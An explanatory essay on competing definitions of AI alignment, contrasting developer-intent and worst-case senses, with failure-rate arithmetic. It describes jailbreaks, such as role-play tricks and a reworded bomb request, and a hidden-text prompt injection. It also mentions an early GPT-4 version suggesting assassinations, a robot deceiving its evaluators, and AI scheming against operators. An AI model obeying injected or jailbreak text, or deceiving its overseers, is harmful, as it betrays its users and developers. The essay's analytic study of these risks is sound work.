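# Should "AI alignment" mean following developer intent, safety against every input, or both?

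## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the field of research on making artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions, values or norms. Researchers, companies and journalists also call a particular AI model "aligned" or "misaligned", usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People disagree about what a model must do to count as aligned. Some use the word for a model that does what its developer intends on the requests it usually receives. Others reserve it for a model that nobody, however hostile or inventive, can make behave dangerously.

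A hypothetical case shows the difference. A company trains a model to help with everyday writing, arithmetic and programming, and to refuse any help with weapons. Its testers send the model 1,000 ordinary requests. The model replies as the company intended to 999 of them, and in the other it adds up a column of travel expenses incorrectly. Then an outsider spends a week writing a prompt (the text a person gives a model) of about 300 words. Much of it looks like nonsense, but hidden in it is a request for poison gas instructions. The model supplies them, and does so again each of the fifty times she resends the prompt.

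"Aligned" has two legitimate senses, and the research literature uses both. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends. A model can be aligned in this sense even if someone could trick it into misbehaving, just as a bookkeeper who has kept straight accounts for years is honest even if a skilled con man could talk her into signing a false invoice. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as training a model so that it always performs as desired. In this sense, a model is not aligned if some input reliably makes it misbehave, however well it handles other inputs, just as a lock that always opens to a bent hairpin is insecure however many people have tried the handle and failed.

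### How a model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some

The way developers make these models explains how a model can do very well on a thousand requests and very badly on another.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. Whenever the model makes a wrong prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably respond helpfully. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with three more questions, as an exam paper would.

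Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on chosen examples, such as requests paired with good replies, and also uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable replies and penalises the rest, often on the basis of human judgements. To teach refusal, the developer includes requests that the model should turn down, rewards refusals and penalises compliance. The developer must also penalise needless refusals, or the model will turn away a parent who asks which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. Some developers also construct inputs designed to make the model fail and train on those.

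Training gives the model a tendency, spread over a vast number of weights, rather than a rule that it must check before each reply. (A company may put a separate filter around the model to block harmful requests or answers, but the filter is part of the product and doesn't change the model's own behaviour.) The tendency has to carry over to requests unlike any training example. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that no training process can cover everything, because real use contains rare situations that appear only at scale. It adds that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. The outsider in the invented case has found such a situation. Her prompt asks for something that the model refuses when asked plainly, but its wording is very different from anything in the training examples.

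A model's response to an input is also a matter of probability. The model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next piece is, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Two people who send identical text can therefore get different replies, an inconsistency that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the known shortcomings of current systems. It is therefore useful to ask how probable an unacceptable response to a given input is. The probability may be one in a million for a polite request for a cake recipe, but it is close to one for the outsider's prompt. Training raises or lowers these probabilities without forcing any of them to exactly zero.

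### Where the two answers part

People who answer yes in the invented case and people who answer no agree on all of these facts. They disagree about four choices that the word "aligned" leaves open, the first of which is whose intent counts.

Several parties want something from the model. The *developer* is the company that trains it, and the *user* is the person who types the requests. Often another business between them builds a product on the model, such as a bank with a customer service assistant. These names vary, which causes confusion. OpenAI calls these business customers "developers", while the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies "AI developer" to any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI. The glossary also does not specify whose intentions alignment refers to; they may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

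*Developer intent* is what the company training a model wants it to do, as stated in its published specification and training aims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is one such specification. Much of what a developer wants is for the model to do what the user wants. The *Model Spec* separates hard rules, which neither customers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. The default is against abuse, for example, but a user who asks for a speech mocking him should generally get one. A user who asks for help with a bomb should not get it, whatever else he writes. On most ordinary requests the developer and the user want the same thing, so it doesn't matter whose intent one measures. It matters for the outsider's prompt, because the model did what she wanted when it gave her the instructions, but not what the developer wanted.

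Developer intent also changes. OpenAI has revised its specification considerably since 2024 and usually aims to write it up to three months ahead of how its models currently behave. An unchanged model can therefore fall short of what its developer now wants. OpenAI notes a small effect of this kind when it scores older models against newer policies.

The wrong expense total raises a different question, which is whether "alignment" describes what a model tries to do or what it achieves. The model was trying to give the right total, as the company wanted, but made a mistake. If alignment depends only on what the model tries to do, the mistake is a failure of ability and doesn't count against its alignment. This kind of alignment is usually called *intent alignment*. An AI has it if it is trying to do what a given person or body wants, whether or not it succeeds. If alignment requires success,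 the mistake does count, because the customer files the wrong total whatever the model was trying to do.

"Trying" is a difficult word to apply to a program. At a minimum, it means that the model's behaviour is organised towards some result, so that it would adjust its steps if circumstances changed. Observers have to infer the aim from behaviour, but a model can make an error while pursuing the right aim, or give correct replies in training for reasons its developer never intended. When the model gives out the poison gas instructions, an observer could say that it was trying to follow the company's wishes and was fooled, or that it was trying all along to satisfy whoever was typing, since the 999 good replies fit either description.

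The speakers also have different inputs in mind. The *input distribution* of a model in a given use is the set of inputs it receives there, each counted in proportion to how often it occurs. A homework site and a law firm may run the same model, but the site mostly sends it fractions and book reports while the firm mostly sends it contracts, and the model can do well on one distribution and poorly on the other. The testers' 1,000 requests are a sample from one such distribution. The outsider's prompt would never turn up in that sample by chance. It is an *adversarial input*, one that somebody chooses or builds to make the model fail. If she posts it on a forum and thousands of people paste it in, it joins the distribution, and the model's success rate on everyday traffic drops even though its weights haven't changed.

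Anyone who wants "alignment" to cover hostile inputs must still say which ones. The set might be every text below a certain length. It might also include images, hundred-turn conversations in which each turn is innocent when read alone, or even attacks by people who have downloaded the model and can retrain it. A model could be safe on one of these sets and fail badly on another, so "safe against every input" has a definite meaning only once somebody has stated the set.

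The remaining question is how sure one must be. Before the outsider began her week of work, the testers had seen 999 good replies and no sign of trouble. The model's weights didn't change that week, so the weakness was already there. A thousand well-chosen requests are decent evidence if the testers claim only that the model usually does as the company intends. But if they claim that no input in some large set can produce dangerous help, one counterexample refutes them, and successful tests can't prove them right unless they cover the whole set. They can't test every input, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, different strings of twenty words, about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. To be confident about the whole set, the testers would need an argument that also covers untested inputs.

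Each of the two common uses of "aligned" is a combination of such choices. In the *developer-intent sense*, a model is aligned if it follows developer intent on the inputs it typically meets. In the *worst-case sense*, it is aligned only if somebody has shown with high confidence that it behaves safely on every input in a stated set, including hostile ones. A model can satisfy either sense without satisfying the other, so the worst-case sense is not a stricter version of the developer-intent sense. A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" is safe on all inputs but defeats the purpose its developer built it for. The model in the invented case is aligned in the developer-intent sense but not in the worst-case sense. Other combinations are possible. A hospital, for example, might want a model that follows its doctors' intent on every input that a patient's record could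 contain.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Two kinds of adversarial input matter most for language models, and they differ in who is attacking whom.

A *jailbreak* is an adversarial input by which a user gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The poison gas prompt is one example. For an example with lower stakes, suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal the endings of detective novels. A user asks who the murderer is, and the model declines. The user then says they are rehearsing a play in which the model is a librarian who reads last pages aloud, and the model, in character, names the murderer.

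In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides an instruction in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows it against the wishes of its user and developer. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a page about sourdough bread. The page's owner has added white text on a white background telling any AI that reads it to write a limerick about penguins, and the assistant gives the user the limerick. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) attributes this weakness to the way language models take in text. Instructions and data arrive in one stream with no enforced boundary between them, and the model has only learned rules of thumb for deciding which words to obey.

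Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses "indirect prompt injection" for instructions in web pages, emails or documents, and "direct prompt injection" for a user's own text when it overrides the system's instructions. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, defines a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training, and an injection as any attacker's text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user. By that definition, a person who talks a shop's chatbot into recommending a competitor has carried out an injection, even though no third party is involved. Indirect injection is more useful for working out what "aligned" means, because the attacker is neither the user nor the developer. A jailbreak sets the user against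 the developer, so a model that gives way has at least served its user, whereas the model that follows an injected instruction to write about penguins has served neither.

Prompt injection was a minor nuisance while models only wrote text for a person to read. By 2026 many of them work as *agents*, using web browsers, files and other software to pursue a goal over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. Public claims about alignment can sound contradictory while addressing different questions. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the blogger agarriga argues that intent alignment "is basically happening". In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what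 people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. The first claim is about what models are trying to do and the second is about how rare a disaster must be, so a reader could accept both.

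## How definitions of alignment differ, and the reasons given for each

Anwar and colleagues took the word "trying" from Paul Christiano's essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). Christiano, who was then doing alignment research at OpenAI, calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He admits that this is much narrower than some other definitions, and many researchers still use the broader ones.

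### Trying to do what somebody wants

Christiano illustrates the idea with a human assistant who is doing her best for an employer. She may misunderstand an instruction, or buy a cleaning fluid without knowing that it dulls the floor or without realising that her employer minds. She is still aligned with him, because Christiano uses the word for her motives, not her knowledge or ability. He holds that an AI can likewise be aligned even if it makes a disastrous mistake, such as building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

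Christiano makes this precise with a distinction from philosophy. Suppose an AI sets off to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. The AI is trying to do what the operator wants *de dicto*, because it is acting on the description "what the operator wants". It is not trying to do what the operator wants *de re*, because the particular thing it is trying to do is buy apples, which the operator doesn't want. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so correcting the AI's belief about fruit is not part of making it aligned. But an aligned AI would still care whether its belief was right, because it also tries to learn the operator's preferences in the way the operator wants. It decides whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. If it misjudges this and asks too seldom,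 that is also an honest mistake.

Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise. Nobody can simply infer an AI's motive from the objective it was trained to optimise. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet most people are not trying to have as many descendants as possible. He finds "what the operator wants" even harder to define, and he considers working out its meaning part of the alignment problem.

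The essay also leaves open whether a chatbot's operator is the company or the person typing. Anwar and colleagues specify that the intent is the developer's. They also define "safe" and "assurance", so that "alignment" doesn't have to cover those ideas too. A system is *safe* to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. *Assurance* is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, from tests of its behaviour to the developer's working practices. Keeping the terms separate lets them explain that alignment can make a system safer, but that better alignment makes it more dangerous if the developer intends harm. Their definition of "safe" excludes intended harm, so it doesn't cover a poisoner's use of a chatbot either. They discuss jailbreaks and prompt injections separately, as threats to a model's security.

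### Doing what somebody wants

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a policy paper on how governments and foundations should support alignment work, also bases alignment on the developer's intent, but defines it as the extent to which an AI system *acts* as the developer intended. Because this definition allows degrees of alignment, a wrong expense total makes a model only slightly less aligned. Helping with a bioweapon also makes the model less aligned, because the developer doesn't want it to give that help.

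One of their examples shows that how aligned a model is can depend on whose intent counts. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to avoid harm. When a tester played a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, naming them and giving reasons. Guest and colleagues note that this version was in some sense more aligned with the intent of whoever was typing than the public release was. But it was less aligned with the intent of OpenAI, which put the model through a second round of training to remove such behaviour.

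In *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), the philosopher Raphaël Millière defines the problem as making a system's behaviour consistent with adequate norms, without reference to intent. He chooses a purely behavioural definition because having moral values may require beliefs, desires or self-awareness, which language models plausibly lack. He adopts three norms that Amanda Askell and other researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2021: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A harmless model declines to give dangerous help whether or not the user means any harm.

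Millière's list of harms includes deliberate ones, such as phishing, malware and advice on weapons, so a model falls short of alignment if a fraudster can talk it into writing phishing emails. He concludes that existing alignment methods fail because malicious inputs can reliably bypass them. Anwar and colleagues accept that such attacks work, but they treat a successful attack as evidence about security that doesn't settle what the model was trying to do.

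*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a large survey of the field, is harder to classify. It lists four objectives of alignment: robustness, interpretability (people can understand the system's reasoning), controllability (people can direct and stop it) and ethicality (it respects human norms). Robustness explicitly includes resistance to attack, meaning that the system behaves as intended even on inputs designed to make it fail. The survey also states that an aligned language model ought to refuse harmful requests. But it describes alignment as concerning a system's objectives more than its capabilities, and it lists misuse as a source of risk outside misalignment.

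These statements are consistent if misuse is something a person does with a model, while robustness is a property of the model itself. If a criminal tricks a model into doing something it was trained to refuse, the model lacks robustness. If he simply asks for a fraudulent letter, and the developer never meant the model to refuse such requests, he has misused a model that works as designed. The survey treats the four objectives as means towards systems that follow human intentions and values, and a system can have each of them to a greater or lesser degree. It therefore does not imply that a single jailbreak makes a model misaligned.

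Other surveys classify the same research differently. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts Ji and colleagues with Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who in 2022 treated robustness and monitoring as safety problems separate from alignment. Training a model to withstand jailbreaks counts as alignment work under Ji's classification but as a separate kind of safety work under Hendrycks's.

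Christodorescu and colleagues define an aligned model as one that always performs as desired, and add that perfectly aligned models are safe and secure by definition. They reach this conclusion after quoting two descriptions of alignment. In Wikipedia's, a misaligned system pursues objectives other than the intended ones, while an earlier OpenAI statement refers to making AI "aligned with human values and follow human intent". Neither contains the word "always". Wikipedia's description, like Christiano's, concerns what a system pursues, and a system can pursue the right objective and still fail. By adding "always" and "perfectly", Christodorescu and colleagues turn an aim into a guarantee. They also report that researchers have broken this guarantee by changing a refused request for bomb-making steps into one that means the same and gets an answer.

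### The whole problem of making powerful AI go well

In its broadest sense, alignment is the study of how to build advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes. This includes what an AI is trying to do, whether it succeeds, and whether people have asked it for the right thing.

Its defenders say that this was the original meaning and that Christiano's essay caused the confusion by giving an established word a narrower sense. But both a narrow and a broad sense were in use early on. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that helped to spread the term, called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, which describes its aims. Christiano recalls that he first called his topic "the control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and reserved "the alignment problem" for building AI that shares human values, including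 clarifying those values. He changed his usage after people objected to the word "control". The control problem had also included measures that limit the damage an AI can do without changing its aims, such as locking it in a secure box, and his new definition leaves them out. Which sense came first can't settle which one people should use now.

### Compliance with a written specification

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, defines alignment as robust, reasonable compliance, which covers both developer intent and hostile inputs. An AI *complies* if it keeps to a detailed specification while pursuing whatever objective it is given. Its compliance is *reasonable* if it follows the specification to the letter where the text is clear, and elsewhere follows its spirit in a way that a jury of ordinary people would accept. Barak gives the example of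 the logician Kurt Gödel, who claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would permit a dictatorship. Barak thinks an AI should be able to spot such a reading but be reasonable enough not to act on it.

Compliance is *robust* if it holds even when adversaries supply part of the input. Barak thinks this will matter more as agents take in material from many parties with conflicting interests. He wants developers to be able to reach any number of "nines" in high-stakes applications (three nines means success in 99.9 per cent of cases) by spending more on safety, but he says nobody knows how yet.

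Barak accepts that his approach has drawbacks. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. An AI that puts the rules above its own moral judgement would not overrule its chain of command in such a case. Barak prefers that people write the rules and decide when to break them. He also grants that an AI would be aligned if it faithfully followed a specification demanding as much harm as possible. Anwar and colleagues accept the same consequence when the developer is malicious.

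The companies' usage has moved in a similar direction. In its earlier statement about human values and human intent, OpenAI didn't specify which humans it meant, but in the *Model Spec* it ranks its own rules above the wishes of its customers and users. Google DeepMind sorts the severe risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It treats keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile people as part of addressing misuse, with measures that include restricting access and monitoring use as well as changing the model. On this division, a chemical weapons jailbreak is mainly a problem of misuse.

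| Definition | Whose intent or norms | Trying or doing | Hostile inputs | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The operator's | Trying | Not mentioned | None stated |
| Anwar and colleagues | The developer's | Trying | A separate problem of security | None; evidence comes under "assurance" |
| Guest and colleagues | The developer's | Doing | Covered where the developer wants a refusal | None stated; alignment comes in degrees |
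| Barak | A written specification, as ordinary people would read it | Doing | Covered | As many nines as the stakes demand |
| Ji and colleagues | Human intentions and values | Both, with more weight on aims | Covered, under robustness | No threshold, but gathering evidence is part of alignment |
| Millière | Norms that most people can accept | Doing | Covered | No threshold, but attacks that reliably work count as failure |
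| Christodorescu and colleagues | Human values and intent | Doing | Covered | The model "always" performs as desired |
| Broadest use | Whatever makes the outcome good | The outcome | Covered | None stated |

Confidence is the least specified part of these definitions. Even Christodorescu and colleagues, who use the word "always", don't state which inputs it covers or what kind of evidence would be enough, and the worst-case sense needs both. This gap matters when people say that somebody has or hasn't "solved" alignment. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* rejects two ways of filling it. One would accept an AGI that performs a single very hard task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. The other would require confidence that the solution still works for the most intelligent AI that physics allows. Carlsmith sets his own standard between these two,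 which are far apart.

### Reasons for a narrow word

Christiano leaves honest mistakes out of his definition of alignment because the problems that a broader definition would add seem much less urgent to him and probably need totally different techniques.

The argument about techniques is that different failures need different fixes. In the case of the wrong expense total, if the model can't add, the company can give it a calculator. But if the model can add and has learned in training that managers reward low totals, a calculator won't help. Greater ability could make things worse, because the model would find subtler ways to leave out expenses. The company has to change the model's goal instead. Hostile prompts require other measures, such as filters, identity checks and monitoring. A manager who hears only that the model is "misaligned" doesn't know which of these fixes to use.

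In practice, the methods associated with different definitions overlap. Ji and colleagues count adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail, as an alignment method. Guest and colleagues observe that a single technique often makes a model both more useful and less risky. Barak rejects the separation of motives from abilities and describes safety and alignment as AI capabilities themselves.

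How urgent a problem seems depends on the danger one has in mind. Christiano, writing in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, was thinking about powerful future systems. Barak expects attacks on agents to do serious damage in the real world. But a commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* at LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the risks of AI, replied that misuse by a company's customers is a tiny fraction of the risk from powerful AI, and worried more about an AI that schemes against the people running it. Someone with that worry will naturally want "alignment" to describe what an AI is trying to do, while someone who expects trouble from hostile web pages will find that definition too narrow.

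Even if the problems need entirely different methods, and therefore different names, "alignment" could still cover both, just as "medicine" covers both setting bones and treating infections. Christiano has no strong view on whether "alignment" should be the name for his problem. He insists only that some term must refer to it.

The other argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one covers too much to be useful. If alignment means whatever makes AI turn out well, it includes work on distributing AI's benefits fairly, and even work on making AI more capable if that improves the outcome. Nearly every AI researcher could then claim to work on alignment, and people who disagree about what a good future looks like would disagree about which research belongs to the field.

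Christodorescu and colleagues face a smaller version of this difficulty. If perfectly aligned models are safe by definition, then saying that a model is safe because it is perfectly aligned gives no reason to believe it is safe, and no study can test whether perfect alignment makes models safer. Under a narrow definition, people can ask such questions. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Christiano described a danger that would remain even if AI tried to do what people want. Once machines do much of the thinking, they may change how people discuss and decide what they value. A society that changed its values for the worse in this way would be content with the result, and there would be nobody outside it to notice the error and start again.

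People who favour the broadest use reply that outcomes are what everyone cares about, and that a neat concept can draw researchers towards neat problems rather than important ones. An awkward consequence of their definition is that an AI that wants to kill its operators, but is stopped by its safeguards, would count as aligned because the outcome is fine. Some defenders accept this and compare it to an alliance between states, which can rest on circumstances as much as on goodwill. The comparison fits how the word is used in English, but such an alliance lasts only as long as the circumstances do, and anyone relying on the AI would want to know if its alignment depended on circumstances too.

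The objection that a definition of alignment is empty is much weaker against the definitions used by Millière and by Ji and colleagues. Resistance to attack is a definite property that people can test, and including it doesn't make "alignment" mean everything good.

### Reasons for a broad word

The main reason to define "alignment" broadly is that people outside the field hear "aligned" as "safe". A company may announce that its model is aligned, meaning that it follows the company's intent in ordinary use. A headmaster may then conclude that the model is safe with 600 teenagers, some of whom will try to trick it.

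Guest and colleagues call the general danger a false sense of security. They describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. They also cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a possible case of decision-makers underestimating misuse. Microsoft took Tay down in 2016 after online trolls got it to post abuse. Some companies may even want people to make this mistake. Guest and colleagues borrow the term "safety-washing", modelled on "greenwashing", for work a company does more to look safe than to reduce risk. These examples show how people can overrate a model's alignment, but they don't measure how readers understand the word "alignment".

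Guest and colleagues also argue that the developer's own standard may be too low. A company that expects to earn a great deal from a model will release it once the risk *to the company* is small enough, but other people bear much of the remaining risk and get little of the profit. Improving a bad model can therefore leave society worse off if the improvement is just enough to persuade the company to release it. They call the range where this happens the dangerous valley. Since "aligned" in the developer-intent sense already means doing what the company wants, a listener can easily accept the company's view of acceptable risk as well.

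A broad definition wouldn't solve these problems by itself. A company willing to overstate a narrow success can overstate a broad one too, and outsiders would find the broad claim harder to check because it covers more. A very strict definition is also less useful for comparing models. If "aligned" requires that a model *always* performs as desired, no current language model is aligned, so the term can't help a headmaster choose between two of them.

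Guest and colleagues share the concern about a false sense of security but still use a developer-intent definition. They ask researchers to state which hazards their work addresses and whether it is expected to still help with more capable systems, and they want outside auditors to check these claims. Christodorescu and colleagues ask for similar disclosure about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They give little weight to a report that a model passed unless it also describes how thorough the testers were.

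The argument for defining "alignment" broadly is strongest where readers won't see a definition, such as in a press release or headline. Those readers will usually take the word to mean that the system is safe, because safety is what matters most to them. In a technical paper that defines the term on its first pages, the narrow use misleads few people.

### Qualified terms

Many writers avoid choosing between definitions by adding an adjective. *Outcome alignment*, in contrast to intent alignment, concerns what an AI brings about. Some researchers who study attacks use *adversarial alignment* to mean whether a model still behaves as intended while somebody is trying to break it. With these terms, two people can agree that a model has good intent alignment and poor adversarial alignment, then discuss what to do about it.

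People drop the adjective from "intent alignment". The blogger agarriga claims only that *intent* alignment is basically happening, but the post's title uses "alignment" alone, and a reader who sees only the title will take away a much larger claim. Anwar and colleagues explain once, near the start, that they mean intent alignment, and then write "alignment" in a document with about a hundred pages of main text. When Filan asks Christiano what alignment is, Christiano adds that one could more specifically say intent alignment, but a few minutes later he talks about "messing up alignment". People shorten phrases they use often, and agreeing on terminology is unlikely to stop them.

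The term "value alignment" also has several meanings. Millière uses it for behaviour that meets a modest set of widely accepted norms. Barak uses it for giving an AI human welfare as its main objective, an approach he opposes. Ji and colleagues use it for alignment with moral considerations and note that others use it for alignment in general.

"Intent alignment" is itself ambiguous. If a gambler tells an AI to bet his savings on a horse, but most wants to keep his house, the AI could try to place the bet or succeed in placing it, or it could try to protect the house or succeed in protecting it. "Intent" means trying rather than succeeding, but it doesn't specify whether the AI should try to do what the gambler asked or what he cares about most. For a claim about a particular model, a longer sentence works better than any adjective, such as "the model follows its developer's published rules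 in a given percentage of ordinary customer requests." This is clumsy, but it makes clear how much the word "aligned" leaves out.

### Whether a developer has an intent to follow

All the narrow definitions assume that there is something the developer wants. An essay in *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence written in response to reviews of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this isn't true in the sense the definitions require. A person's wishes conflict, and a company contains many people, so the essay concludes that "aligned to the developers' intent" has no stable meaning.

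According to this argument, an AI that follows its developers' intent must deal with instructions that are ambiguous because they are in ordinary language. It can guess what they mean or ask, but the answer will be ambiguous too, and at some point it must stop asking and act. It must also make trade-offs its instructions don't cover, such as between being helpful and being harmless, as its developers would have made them, even in cases they never imagined. If they ask for something that would be terrible by their own standards, it must recognize this and refuse. An AI that could do all this would be working from a theory of what its developers would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which writers on AI call their "coherent extrapolated volition". This is a far more ambitious target than following instructions, but if the AI falls short of it, its actions will at some point differ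 from what its developers want.

Another difficulty is that someone other than the company, such as a disgruntled programmer, could take over the channel through which the AI learns what the company wants and send his own instructions. If the AI obeys him, it evidently cares about the messages it receives rather than what the company intends. If it ignores him, it must be judging the company's intent by some other means, which the company may not be able to inspect.

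One reply limits the claim to the short term. People may have no coherent intent about the next fifty years, but someone who says "book me a table for two at eight" has a definite intent, and an AI can follow the instruction as the speaker meant it. This reply works for the restaurant booking, but it doesn't resolve the case of the programmer, whose false instructions may also concern the short term.

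An AI can check a suspicious order against a specification that the company has published, and outsiders can read the same text to see the standard for rejecting the order. A company can also have an intent without having a single mind. Courts regularly decide what a company or legislature intended even though its members disagreed, and the answer is usually clear. Intent can be hard to determine in some cases and still be clear in others. For example, every faction at a chatbot company wants travel expenses added up correctly.

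But developer intent is still unclear in places. Barak, who puts more weight on specifications than anyone else cited here, says that nobody has an automatic way to find and settle their contradictions, and he relies on the judgment of an imaginary jury to fill the gaps. How much this matters depends on who chooses the inputs. Ordinary users seldom run into contradictions in the rules, so developer intent is clear enough for most of their requests. Attackers look for contradictions on purpose, and a very capable AI working unsupervised for weeks, which is the essay's main concern, could reach them on its own. In both cases, a developer can at least name in advance some results that the model must never produce, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. People can judge whether a model has broken such a rule without knowing everything else its developer wants.

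## Average failure, worst-case failure and the arithmetic between them

Once a developer has named a result its model must never produce, testers can measure how often the model produces it. They can average over ordinary traffic or look for the input on which the model fails most often. The two failure rates can differ by a factor of a million for the same model.

### Two failure rates

Let x be an input and q(x) the probability that the model gives an unacceptable response to it. Because the model picks each word partly at random, q(x) can be any number from 0 to 1. In the invented case of the chatbot and the outsider, q(x) was tiny for most everyday requests and close to 1 for the poison gas prompt.

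The *average failure rate* is the mean of q(x) over the input distribution. If D(x) is the share of the model's traffic that consists of input x, then

average failure rate = Σ D(x) q(x),

where Σ means adding up over every input. Suppose 90 per cent of the messages to a model ask for one recipe, with q = 0.0001, and 10 per cent ask one tax question, with q = 0.02. The average is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00209, or about one failure in 480 messages. An input that nobody sends has D(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the average, even if the model would fail on it every time.

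The *worst-case failure rate* is the largest q(x) among the inputs in some set S:

worst-case failure rate = max q(x), for x in S.

The worst-case rate does not depend on D(x), so a rare input counts as much as a common one. If S contains only the recipe request and the tax question, the worst-case rate is 0.02. Adding the poison gas prompt to S raises the rate to nearly 1.

The worst-case failure rate is undefined until someone specifies the set of inputs. The widest choice, every string of text up to some length, is easy to define but includes strings that nobody knows how to write. Evan Hubinger gives an extreme example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. It uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public challenge, whose two prime factors nobody has published. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains those primes has a worst-case failure rate of 1 over all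 strings, because a string containing them exists, even though no tester could produce it.

One could restrict S to plausible strings, meaning those a person might ordinarily type. This removes the RSA-2048 string, but it also removes the outsider's page of near-nonsense, which she actually sent. Security engineers would more naturally restrict S to the strings an attacker can find within a set limit, such as a week of work or $10,000 of computing, much as manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes a burglar would need to open them. The worst-case rate can then change while the model stays the same, because the RSA-2048 string is outside the set today but would enter it if a mathematician published the primes.

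In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes language models that look aligned on natural inputs, but people want them to be aligned "in some worst-case setting". That phrase leaves open which set of inputs the worst case is drawn from, so two people who agree with him may have very different sets in mind.

"Worst-case" and "high-confidence" are also separate demands, though they often appear together. Suppose a bank checks a random 100,000 of its chatbot's conversations and finds 100 failures. It can be very sure that the average failure rate is between about 0.08 and 0.12 per cent, but it has learned almost nothing about the worst input a customer could send. By contrast, the maker of a program that can only print "yes" or "no" can be certain that no input will make it print a phone number, without knowing anything about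 who will use it. A worst-case estimate can also be uncertain. If testers attack a model for a weekend and their best prompt works 30 per cent of the time, they know that the worst-case rate is at least about 30 per cent, but they can't set an upper limit because a better prompt may exist.

### Two models and a million inputs

Suppose a model can receive only a million different inputs, all equally likely. Model A always fails on one of them and never on the rest. Model B fails 1 per cent of the time on every input.

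On average, A fails one time in a million and B fails one time in a hundred, so A's failure rate is 10,000 times lower. In the worst case, A fails every time and B fails one time in a hundred, so A's failure rate is 100 times higher.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Worst-case failure rate | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 ordinary requests | 0.01% | 63% |
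| Chance of at least one failure in 100 tries by someone who knows A's bad input | 100% | 63% |

An attacker who tries inputs in random order needs about half a million attempts, on average, to find A's bad one. That may deter her, but only one person has to do the search. Once she posts the input on a forum, everyone else can break A on the first try. With B, any input will do, but each attacker has to keep trying, and 100 tries give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

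The two models also need different repairs. A's developer can block the bad input once somebody reports it. B has no single bad input to block, but for simple choices, such as whether to refuse, its developer can have the model answer each request three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Voting therefore cuts B's failure rate on every input by a factor of more than thirty. It doesn't help A, because A gives the same wrong answer to its bad input all three times.

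Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a failure would do. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes ones, where avoiding the worst failures matters. If a failure is a wrong expense total, A is plainly better. If it is a working recipe for a nerve agent, neither model is acceptable, because even B's low worst-case failure rate gives little protection when anyone can send the same request a few hundred times.

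There is a bridge between the two rates, but it is narrow. No single input can contribute more to the average than the whole average, so D(x) q(x) is at most the average failure rate, and therefore

q(x) ≤ average failure rate ÷ D(x).

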